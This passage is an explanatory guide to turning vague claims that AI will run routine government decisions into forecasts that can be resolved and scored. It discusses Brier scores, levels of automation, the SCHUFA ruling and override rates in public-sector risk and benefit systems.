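# How to turn claims that AI will take over institutional decisions into forecasts that can be resolved and scored

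## What a forecast needs before anyone can settle it

To score forecasts, someone first writes a question about the future. Others answer it with probabilities, and after the event somebody *resolves* it by declaring the answer. The written rules on which evidence settles the question, and how, are its *resolution criteria*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the US intelligence community tested rival research teams in this way on more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

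Predictions about AI and institutions rarely come in this form. The running example here is a common type of claim: "AI will run most routine governance by the end of 2030." Two people could agree on every fact in 2030 and still disagree about whether this claim came true, even though it has a deadline and sounds definite.

Two observers can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether AI has come to run most routine governance. In December 2030, for example, software in one country might grant 70 per cent of benefit applications without an official looking at them, while officials decide the other 30 per cent, including every refusal. Software might also draft nearly all building permits, which officials sign after a few seconds each, changing two in a hundred. Ministers and elected councils would still write the rules. One observer could conclude that the claim came true, since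 software handles most cases and the signatures are a formality. The other could conclude that it failed, since people make the rules, decide the hard cases and answer for mistakes in court. An audit could not settle the argument, because they disagree about what "run", "most", "routine" and "governance" mean, and about whether one country is enough.

### Three dated claims

Governments and research firms publish claims with the same weakness. In March 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80 per cent of governments will deploy AI agents to automate routine decision-making by 2028. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Gartner did not define "deploy" or "routine", or say whether a town council counts as a government. On a loose reading, a government would qualify if one office used one agent to sort parking appeals. Gartner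 also predicted that by 2029, 70 per cent of government agencies will require a "human in the loop", a person with a part in the process, for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Both predictions could come true without bringing the two observers any closer to agreement.

An earlier prediction is more specific because it gives a threshold and a starting point. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2029, 60 per cent of government agencies will use AI agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens, up from less than 10 per cent in 2025. But in the announcement, Gartner names no dataset where an outsider could look up either figure, and it defines agents to include "semiautonomous" software, so a tool that prepares replies for a clerk to send might qualify.

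The United Arab Emirates has set a target rather than made a prediction, and the target's wording has changed. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to shift half of government "sectors and services" within two years to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). By May the target was at least half of federal "services and operations" (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). A news agency report in August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), used the wording "operations, services, and tasks". In late November Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* used "sectors, services and processes" and still gave the deadline as within two years, although seven months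 had passed since the announcement.

The share of sectors that use agents differs from the share of tasks that agents do, since a government could place one agent in each of half its sectors and leave nearly all its tasks as they were. The deadline is April 2028 if the two years run from the first announcement and November 2028 if they run from the latest report. Official statements also differ on the role of people, so a critic and a supporter could each quote one in 2028. In April the prime minister spoke of AI models that can act "without human intervention", while in August the Emirati official Huda Al Hashimi summed up the project as "Human leads, AI enables".

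### The parts of a resolvable forecast

A forecast that others can settle has five parts: an event or quantity, a date, a source, a resolver and a probability.

A forecast needs to name the event or quantity that the resolver will look for. Questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, are generally about whether an event will happen by a date, when it will happen, or what value a quantity will have by then. One question was about the four-week average of new US jobless claims in July 2021. It resolved to a number, 395,000, so nobody had to judge whether the labour market was "weak".

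A forecast needs a deadline, because without one nobody can refute the claim that the event will happen eventually. Tetlock and his co-authors describe how forecasters in trouble make this claim, or say that the event almost happened. The deadline also has to be exact. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and a twelve-month difference matters a great deal in this field.

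The source is the publication or record that the resolver will consult. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend using figures that a reliable body publishes regularly and planning for the case where publication stops. This is a practical worry for a question about government in 2030, because a new administration can drop a statistical series or change what it counts.

The resolver is the person, panel, platform or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the platform's administrators, not a question's author, may resolve public questions. The Emirati project shows why such a rule is useful. Dubai Media Office reports that teams under each minister or head of entity will set the targets and the indicators for judging the change. Under the April announcement, the government will assess ministers and directors general by how well and how fast they adopt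 the change. The people who choose the indicators therefore have a stake in the results. An outside forecaster would want a different resolver, even though this stake is not evidence of cheating.

The last thing a forecast needs is a probability. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a chance as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Whoever says it can claim success whether or not the event happens. "Will" is little better, since few people who write it mean certainty.

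| Claim | Event or quantity | Date | Source | Resolver | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running claim | "Run most routine governance" | End of 2030 | None | None | None |
| Gartner, September 2025 | Share of agencies automating over half of citizen transactions | "By 2029" | None named | None named | None |
| Gartner, March 2026 | Share of governments using agents for routine decisions | "By 2028" | None named | None named | None |
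| UAE target, April and May 2026 | Half of sectors, services or operations | "Within two years" | Indicators still to be set | The government's own teams | None |

This invented forecast has all five parts: "There is a 30 per cent chance that the labour ministry's statistics for 2030, as published by 30 June 2031, will show that more than half of first decisions on unemployment benefit were fully automated; a panel of three named auditors will resolve the question." A fully automated decision is one that takes effect without a human acting on that case. The forecast covers only one benefit in one country, and its author may turn out to be badly wrong, but everyone will be able to recognise the error.

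Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The average of their forecasts will also be uninformative, because it mixes answers to two different questions.

### The clairvoyance test

The clairvoyance test is a quick check for missing definitions. Metaculus credits it to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting. The writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant and asks whether that person could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened.

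The clairvoyant would struggle to answer "Will the US decline as a world power?" because even someone who could see every trade figure and every fleet in 2050 would have to ask what "decline" means. The running claim fails the test for the same reason. A clairvoyant who could see everything in every government office in December 2030 would know how long each official looked at each file, but would still have to ask whether a four-second glance counts as a human decision.

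Metaculus advises writers to replace a broad question, such as whether America will decline, with several specific ones. It suggests asking whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether federal debt held by the public will pass 200 per cent of GDP. A *question set* is a group of resolvable questions that together stand for one broad claim.

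Even these example questions need more work. Only the GDP question has a date and a source, and it is still ambiguous. The IMF publishes GDP both at market exchange rates and adjusted for price differences between countries, and China already ranks first on the adjusted measure. The answers to the three questions may also conflict. The US could fall to second place in GDP while the dollar keeps its position, and a reader would then have to decide how much weight to give each answer. Splitting a vague claim into separate questions brings out disagreement about the weights before the results are in, when neither side knows which weighting will favor it.

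### The Brier score

Once a question has an answer, forecasters need a measure of how close they came. The commonest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a resolvable version of the running claim a probability of 0.8. If the answer is yes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the answer is no, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. (Glenn Brier's original formula adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes", which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the US intelligence tournament used this original version, so scores from different places need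 checking before anyone compares them.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 but reports 1.0 to sound sure expects an 80 per cent chance of scoring 0 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 1, for an expected score of 0.20. Reporting 0.8 lowers the expected score to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is better. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest only when *p* = *q*.

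Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, made the same point in a discussion of the intelligence analysts who tracked Osama bin Laden to a compound in Pakistan. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that careers follow other rules, because an analyst who says 95 per cent and is right does fine, but one who says 100 per cent and is right becomes the person everyone consults. The objection applies with some force to public predictions about AI, where a bold round number draws attention and a miss several years later may have few consequences. Scoring cannot remove the temptation to overstate confidence, but it penalises overconfident misses more heavily. Gartner gave no number, so a grader would have to invent one. If Gartner's "will" means a probability of 1, a miss scores 1.00, the worst possible result, but if it means 0.7, a miss scores 0.49.

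### Precision against relevance

The easiest questions to settle are often the least important. For example, Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers to ask for the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a yearly rating of political rights and civil liberties. Anyone will be able to look up that score, but a person worried about collapse would learn only a little from it, because a country can lose freedoms without collapsing.

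The Emirati plan contains the same contrast. One of the targets Gokulan lists is to train 80,000 federal employees in AI. A clerk could verify this from attendance records, but it wouldn't show who decides a visa application. Another target is a 90 per cent improvement in the quality and accuracy of government work. This is closer to what citizens care about, but it can't be checked without a starting measurement.

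Figures exist where some office already needed to count something, and no office has needed to measure how far officials defer to software. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier programs for writing forecasting questions relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which made the questions less varied and less useful. The paper's system uses language models to write and resolve questions in bulk. This reduces the work needed for each question, but a question produced this way can still fail to test the claim that matters.

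Long time horizons make the problem worse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting catastrophes, describes a "rigor-relevance trade-off", in which the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously. The best evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions that resolve much sooner. In the US intelligence tournament, the winning team's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. But the questions were mostly about events between a month and a year ahead. AI Impacts quotes a typical one, which asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. A claim about 2030 is well outside that range, so the tournament's success rate does not apply to it.

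A question set eases the trade-off. Some of its questions can be narrow and quick to resolve, while others stay close to the claim and take longer or need a panel's judgement. The procedure for building and using one has six steps:

1. Define the terms, above all "decision", "made by AI", "routine" and "most".
2. Choose *indicators*, the observable quantities or events that will stand for the claim.
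3. Find the data, such as governments' published lists of their AI systems and official statistics on decisions.
4. Write the resolution criteria, with rules for odd cases such as Albania's AI minister.
5. Decide the outcome, with a way to handle disputes and to *annul* a question, which means closing it without an answer so that no forecast on it counts.
6. Score the forecasts, on each question and across the set.

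Forecast writers often have to go back a step. If nobody publishes the figures for a promising indicator, they must either use a weaker one or persuade someone to start collecting the data. They can test the procedure before 2030 on older predictions, including the forecasts that machines would manage organisations and that computers could take over 47 per cent of US jobs.

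## Defining "decision", "made by AI", "routine" and "most"

A hypothetical benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Software renews 600,000 awards by fixed rules, such as "renew if income is still below the limit", and no official looks at them. In another 250,000 cases, a model trained on past files recommends a decision, and an official approves it with one click. Officials decide the remaining 150,000 cases themselves.

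The share of decisions that AI makes in this agency could be 0, 25, 60 or 85 per cent, depending on what counts as "made by AI". It is 0 per cent if only a trained model acting without an official counts, because that never happens here, and 25 per cent if the model's approved recommendations count. It is 60 per cent if any software counts but no official may touch the case, and 85 per cent if every answer that came from software counts. The running claim about "most routine governance" looks wrong at 25 per cent and right at 60 per cent, although both figures describe the same agency in the same year.

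### "Decision"

Decisions on individual cases can be counted, unlike other parts of governance such as drafting laws, setting budgets and negotiating with other governments. Narrowly defined, a decision is an official act that grants, refuses, changes or ends a right or duty of a particular person or organisation. Agencies usually record such acts because the person affected may appeal. But this definition leaves out much that affects people without formally changing their rights or duties, such as a score that determines how closely the police protect a woman from a violent partner.

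"Decision" has a broader meaning in European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation never defines "decision", but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. A forecast that used this meaning would also cover police risk scores, but a resolver would probably struggle to find a count of everything that significantly affects someone.

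Even the narrow definition requires a recorded event. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied the Swedish Public Employment Service, where a model recommends whether a jobseeker should search alone or join a support programme, and a caseworker decides. The data included every recommendation but no single variable for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it from other records, for example by assuming that a caseworker had referred anyone who started a programme within three months. The model also ran during routine updates, when nobody was making a decision. An outsider with only an annual report could not have worked out how many decisions were made.

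Counting cases also leaves out the decisions of whoever designs the software. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to training and other help. By law, the help was supposed to suit each person's needs. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal documents to show that the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20, 60 and 20 per cent of people in the three groups. The ministry later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without announcing it, and estimated that the change would affect hundreds of thousands of people. A count of case decisions would not include this choice. Every case in a country could go through software while ministers and civil servants kept full control of the outcomes, so a forecast about case decisions should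 not claim to measure who holds power.

The most workable unit is the first decision on an application, renewal or review. Leaving out appeals avoids counting a case twice, but the count then doesn't show how often a person later corrects the result.

### "Made by AI": scales of automation

Engineers needed a vocabulary for shared control long before governments did. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers operate underwater vehicles from a distance, and their ten-level scale is still the usual starting point. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form that most later writers use:

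| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides |
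| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Fully automated decisions start at level 6, and the one-click approvals in the invented agency are at level 5. The boundary is clearly defined, but the agency could easily move decisions across it. It could replace its "approve" button with an "object" button and send out every recommendation that nobody stopped within a day. Officials might read as many files as before, but up to 250,000 more decisions would count as fully automated, raising the agency's fully automated share from 60 to as much as 85 per cent.

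A single level of automation also cannot describe a whole procedure. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. For example, people gather nearly all the information for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, but the analysis is almost entirely automatic. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, prison staff interview each inmate and enter the risk factors, and software turns them into a low, medium or high risk. Other staff then confirm or change the result, and justice professionals decide on parole.

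Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators, agree with a colleague's suggestion that models like this scale may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The Polish tool supports their view. It was designed only to give advice, which puts it around level 4. But *Profiling the unemployed* (HIIG, 2018), an article from a German internet research institute, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker. Others used its result as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the result to what the unemployed person expected. Anyone writing a question that refers to a level of automation therefore has to specify whether it means the level described in the manual, which an outsider can easily check, or the level in actual use, which is harder to check.

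### Fixed rules and learned models

In a fixed-rule system, people write down the conditions and weights, while in a learned model an algorithm estimates them from past data. The Polish tool used fixed rules. Each answer to its 24 questions earned between 0 and 8 points, and the tool multiplied the totals by set coefficients and compared the results with set boundaries. The Swedish tool is a learned model, trained on the records of earlier jobseekers, that uses 26 facts about a jobseeker to predict their chance of finding work within six months.

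Counting fixed rules as AI changes the result for the invented agency by 60 percentage points. One argument for counting them is that a person who loses a benefit is in the same position whichever technique produced the letter. Article 22 also covers automated processing of every kind. The argument against is that computers have applied fixed rules to taxes and benefits for decades. If those decisions count, the running claim may have been true in some agencies before anyone made it, and we would learn nothing about recent AI from a "yes" in 2030.

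Restricting the claim to learned models fits what people now mean by AI, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a system is learned. The Polish ministry kept its formula secret until a court ordered disclosure, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur mention a 2020 academic article that mistook the points system for AI. Some systems combine learned models with rules. The Swedish model's score is learned, but the cut-offs that turn it into a recommendation are rules, which the employment service changed in September 2022. RisCanvi is even harder to classify. AlgorithmWatch reports that it contains no machine learning and that the prison administration considered adding some but saw no significant improvement. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, describes it as developed from data about past releases. These descriptions can both be accurate, since a formula's weights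 can be derived from old data and then left unchanged for years.

A workable test for AI is whether an algorithm estimated from data at least some of the weights that determine the answer. Large language models pass this test and the Polish points system fails it. RisCanvi would probably pass, which will surprise people who think of it as a questionnaire. A forecasting question that covers such tools should therefore name each one.

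### The SCHUFA ruling

A company or agency can say that its software only advises and somebody else decides. The CJEU examined this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

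A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22. The CJEU said that Article 22 requires a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It held that the score counted as a decision because the concept is broad, and that the processing was automated because SCHUFA's software produced the score. On the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks draw "strongly" on the score, so that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". It concluded that when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, calculating the score is itself a decision.

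The CJEU also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Similarly, if a forecast treats the last person to handle a file as the decision-maker, an agency can keep its measured AI share at zero by having an employee sign each decision.

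By analogy, the 250,000 one-click approvals in the invented agency could count as decisions by the model, which gives the figure of 25 per cent. But the ruling has weaknesses as a counting rule. A resolver would have to put numbers on "strongly" and "almost all". The evidence concerned only low scores, so it leaves open whether a high score settles a case in the same way. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU took the description of the banks' behaviour from the referring court. A resolver in 2030 would need someone to establish the equivalent facts for every system in the question. A single loan application could also be counted twice, as one decision by SCHUFA and another by the bank.

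The law may change before 2030. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft compromise among member states had dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their joint position on the package in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that negotiations on the final text would follow. A question that uses the legal definition should therefore quote the wording instead of referring to "Article 22".

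### Signatures and override rates

A signature proves that a person had the chance to disagree, but not that they read the file, formed a view or felt free to reject the recommendation. Caseworkers in Polish job centres had to give a reason only when they departed from the computer's result, so agreeing was always less work. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same job centres, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology, as well as to the mental habits of individual clerks.

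The override rate, the share of recommendations that the responsible human changes, is the simplest measure of what happens after the software has given its answer. A few rates are public:

| System | Recommendation | Share that officials change | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Which group an unemployed person belongs in | Under 4 per cent | Academic study |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk that an inmate reoffends | About 5 per cent or less | An official's estimate |
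| VioGén, Spain | Risk of repeated violence by a partner | About 5 per cent | Statements by officials |
| Swedish employment service | Search alone or join a programme | 13 per cent | Inferred from 130,705 decisions in 2022 |

The Polish figure comes from *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). For RisCanvi, an official in Catalonia's justice department told AlgorithmWatch that human validators choose the same result as the tool in 95 per cent of cases, "if not more". The figure for VioGén, which the Spanish police use to assess women who report violence, comes from *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

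These rates don't prove that the software decides. Eticas, in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the 95 per cent that the police leave the decision to an algorithm, and *El Estado algorítmico* uses VioGén and RisCanvi to argue that the human oversight EU law requires is ineffective in practice. They may be right about VioGén. The police are trained in overruling it, and the New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, the system had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. But those cases came to light because they ended in a death, so we can't tell from them how often an attentive officer should have disagreed with the system.

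A low override rate is also what one would see if officials and software simply agreed. Castillo Ocaranza finds RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts, so frequent agreement is no surprise. Some algebra separates agreement from deference. Let *i* be the share of cases in which officials, judging alone, would disagree with the system, and let *r* be the override rate. If officials never overrule a recommendation they agree with, the share of disagreements in which they give way is

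*d* = 1 − *r*/*i*

If the override rate is 5 per cent, officials who would disagree in 5 per cent of cases never give way (*d* = 0), while those who would disagree in 20 per cent give way in three quarters of the cases where they disagree (*d* = 0.75). Published override rates provide *r*, but estimating *i*, the rate at which officials would disagree on their own, requires an experiment in which some officials work without seeing the recommendation.

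Douglas County, Colorado, ran a trial in which it randomly gave some of its child welfare teams a risk score between 1 and 20 and withheld it from others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They found only two in which staff changed their decision because of a high score. Staff mostly ignored middling scores, and when a score contradicted their own view they explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history. In this county, then, when a decision matched the score, it was usually because the staff's own judgment happened to agree with it. The evidence comes from one office soon after the tool was introduced, and the teams knew that a camera was recording them.

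The override rate can also understate human influence. Some Polish caseworkers chose their answers to get the group they wanted, and these cases appear in the records as agreement with the computer. In Sweden, caseworkers needed a committee's approval for some departures from the model, so the 13 per cent partly reflects the office's rules.

A high rate of overruling the algorithm also doesn't show that people are judging well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in the United States and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. In Sweden, Rambjer estimates that only a fifth of caseworkers beat the model at identifying jobseekers who would find work without help. In a forecast about who decides, however, a bad decision by a person still counts as a human decision.

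The most informative figure would be the override rate on recommendations known to be wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a fault had caused the tool to display incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. An agency could repeat this test deliberately by planting a few false recommendations and counting how many its officials override. Until agencies do this and publish the results, an override rate is better used as supporting evidence than as the rule for resolving a question.

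### "Routine"

The worst definition of "routine" is also the most natural one, that a decision is routine if it needs no human judgement. Whenever software took over a type of decision, people would start to call it routine, and the claim that AI runs routine governance could never fail. (Predictions that machines will replace "middle management" have the same weakness when they don't say which jobs count.)

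A legal definition of "routine" avoids this circularity. Some laws have an "if …, then …" form: if the applicant is over 67 and has paid in for 35 years, the pension is a set amount. Others set a goal, list the interests that officials must weigh and leave the weighing to them. A forecasting question could define decisions under "if …, then …" laws as routine, and a resolver could check by reading the statute. But governments also automate decisions under the second kind of law. Polish law required help "appropriate" to a person's "needs", and the regulation under it listed fifteen factors without giving their weights. The ministry converted all this into points, and software sorted unemployed people across the whole country. The legal definition would not count those decisions as routine.

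Defining "routine" as low-stakes comes closest to everyday speech. Most people would call renewing a parking permit routine, but not removing a child from its parents. However, stakes are a matter of degree, so two resolvers could draw the line in different places. They could disagree even about the parking permit, since a disabled driver may depend on it to get to work.

Volume is easier to check. A question could count a type of decision as routine if an agency took it at least 10,000 times in a base year, such as 2025. This definition will include some grave decisions. Catalan prisons reassess every inmate's risk at least every six months, and American child protection agencies deal with reports about more than seven million children a year. The question's author should therefore publish the list of decision types before anyone makes a forecast, so that readers can object to doubtful entries.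 The list should then stay fixed. If it changed with the agency's practice, officials could move difficult cases into a new category and raise the automated share without automating anything.

### "Most"

"Most" should mean more than half, and a question should say so, because some readers will expect something closer to nine-tenths. What the half is a half of matters more. The invented agency can count cases, money, staff hours or people, and a few more assumptions are enough to compare them:

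- **Money.** A renewal is worth €500, a case that goes to the model €400 and an officer's case €4,000, which makes €1 billion in all.
- **Staff hours.** Before the agency had any software, an officer needed 5 minutes for a renewal, 30 minutes for a case that now goes to the model and 90 minutes for each of the others. The total is 400,000 hours.
- **People.** The renewals concern 150,000 people who each renew four times a year. The model's cases concern 250,000 people and the officers' cases 100,000, and nobody is in two groups.

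| What counts as "made by AI" | Cases | Money | Staff hours before automation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned model decides and no official acts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A learned model's answer stands, with or without approval | 25% | 10% | 31% | 50% |
| Any software decides and no official acts | 60% | 30% | 13% | 30% |
| Any software's answer stands, with or without approval | 85% | 40% | 44% | 80% |

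Only three of the sixteen figures are above half. Fixed-rule renewals far outnumber the model's recommendations, but the recommendations account for more than twice as many staff hours because each one replaced a longer piece of work.

Cases are the easiest to count because agencies already keep the numbers. But simple cases are the most common and the first to be automated, so counting cases tends to give the highest automated share. It can also inflate that share by including decisions that no human ever made. *Automation* (2003), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines automation more narrowly, as a device independently doing something that a human formerly did. An agency that checked every award monthly instead of quarterly would triple its automated renewals without handing over any human work.

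Weighting decisions by money makes large awards count for more, and auditors check the amounts. This works for benefits, taxes and contracts, but not for parole decisions, which involve no sum of money. Because a refusal pays nothing, a forecasting question has to use the amount at stake instead of the amount paid.

Staff hours from before automation come closest to measuring how much work has passed from people to machines. Current hours understate the software's share. If each one-click approval takes a minute, the agency's staff now spend about 4,200 hours on approvals and 225,000 on their own cases. The 85 per cent of decisions that come from software would then account for 1.8 per cent of the hours, and that figure would fall as the software improved. The pre-automation hours are usually an estimate, and they become less meaningful as the years pass.

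Counting people shows how many have had a machine decide about them, which is what citizens are most likely to ask. But an agency has to link its records across systems to produce this count. In a real agency, many people would have both an automated renewal and an officer's decision in the same year, so the shares of people with each kind of decision would add up to more than 100 per cent.

A forecast that covers several agencies also needs a rule for combining their results. Gartner's prediction about citizen transactions is a count of agencies, so a village office counts as much as a national tax authority. If all the cases are added together instead, one large tax authority could determine the result for the whole country.

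### A default definition

For most purposes the following wording is a reasonable place to start:

> In calendar year 2030, more than half of the first decisions of the listed types, counted together across the named government, took effect without an official acting on the individual case.

The list contains every type of decision the government made at least 10,000 times in the base year, and it stays fixed after forecasting opens. An official who approves a batch of 5,000 results at once has not acted on any of the cases individually. Fixed rules and learned models both count, so the question should say "automated" and use "AI" only in its title or background note.

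The main advantage is that an agency can record whether an official acted on a file, and some national agencies already publish such figures. Someone would have to investigate to find out how strongly the official relied on a recommendation, or whether an algorithm estimated the weights.

The default has two drawbacks. First, it resolves "yes" for the invented agency, at 60 per cent, although the learned model there decides nothing alone. Writers should look up the share in the base year before they open the question, because if it is already above half, they are asking about something that has already happened. They can add a second question limited to learned models, though it may be harder to resolve. Second, the default leaves out the 250,000 one-click approvals. If officials approved everything a model proposed, one file at a time, the share of decisions counted as made by AI would be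 zero, so forecasters who expect that future need a separate question about override rates.

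## Choosing indicators that track the claim

Many governments don't publish the share of first decisions that take effect without an official acting on the case, which is the figure the default definition requires. Forecasters therefore also need other indicators, and the easiest figures to find are often poor ones.

### Finding candidates

One way to find indicators is to ask people who disagree about a claim what they expect to happen. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, did this for the future of the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, a question about as vague as the running claim. Page interviewed 17 people with a professional interest in the subject. They imagined that in five years the relationship was better or worse than they expected, and gave the most likely reasons. From their answers, Page chose two outcome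 measures (contracts between the two sides, and the department's access to technical talent), six factors that might affect them, such as Chinese military aggression, and 19 metrics that people could forecast.

For the running claim, the outcome measures would include the automated share of decisions and the override rate. The factors would include laws that let software decide alone and the number of caseworkers an agency employs. A law can change years before any office changes its practice, or without any office ever doing so, so questions only about factors could all resolve "yes" while officials still decided every case.

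People also need to agree on what a rise or fall in an indicator would mean. In Page's study, nearly half of those who expected the relationship to improve thought a stronger US technology sector would help it, and none of the others did. Similarly, one observer could take a falling override rate as a sign that officials are giving up, and another as a sign that the software has improved. The author of a question set should write down which direction of change in each indicator would support the claim before the figures arrive.

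### Four tests

Asking four questions catches most bad indicators. Does the indicator change as the claim becomes truer? Can it change for unrelated reasons? Can someone with a stake in the outcome easily change it? Will anyone still be publishing it on the forecast's end date?

Some figures about AI and government are poor indicators of who makes decisions. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) scores countries on whether they have governance frameworks, government initiatives and civil society activity related to responsible AI. It does not assess whether these measures work or how AI systems affect people. A country could rise in the ranking by publishing a strategy while its officials decided as many cases as before.

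Even an indicator closely related to the claim can move the wrong way. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that portable music players gave people a different way to hear music rather than automating concert halls. Similarly, a government could stop asking parents to apply for child benefit and start paying when a hospital registers a birth. If the agency no longer recorded a decision in these cases, the automated share of its recorded decisions could fall even though software had taken over the work.

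When an indicator moves for reasons unrelated to the claim, the cause is often a change in the mix of cases. Suppose an agency automates 80 per cent of renewals and 20 per cent of new claims, and each makes up half of its caseload. Its automated share is 50 per cent. If renewals grow to three quarters of the caseload, the share rises to 65 per cent, although the agency handles both types of case as it did before. Calculating the share for each type of decision and weighting the results by the base year's mix removes this effect.

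One way to judge how easily an indicator can be manipulated is to ask what someone would have to do to move it by ten points. Metaculus' *Business leaders describing their AI deployment mature in 2029* (2025) asks what percentage of leaders will use the word "mature", and three forecasters produced an estimate of 75.4 per cent. Executives can move this figure by choosing a different adjective. The share of decisions that are automated is harder to move, but an agency can still do it by replacing an "approve" button with an "object" button. A ministry that wants to look modern will prefer a high figure, while one that fears lawsuits over automated decisions may lower it by adding a signature to every file.

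An agency is most likely to keep publishing a figure when a law requires it, when the agency has already published it for several years, and when auditors or budget officials also use it and would complain if it stopped. Sempere contrasts researchers who repeat a survey every few years with a standing arrangement that guarantees the next one. A question that closes in 2030 needs either that kind of guarantee or a second source.

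### Six ways to miss the point

*Best practices for question writing*, part of the online guide AI Forecasting Dictionary, lists six ways a question can fail to capture what its author wanted to know. Most of its examples are about technical progress, but questions about government can fail in the same ways.

*Ambiguity* means that a key term has more than one meaning. "Will AI make the final decision on most asylum claims in Germany in 2030?" is ambiguous because "final" could refer to the asylum office's decision or to the outcome of any appeal.

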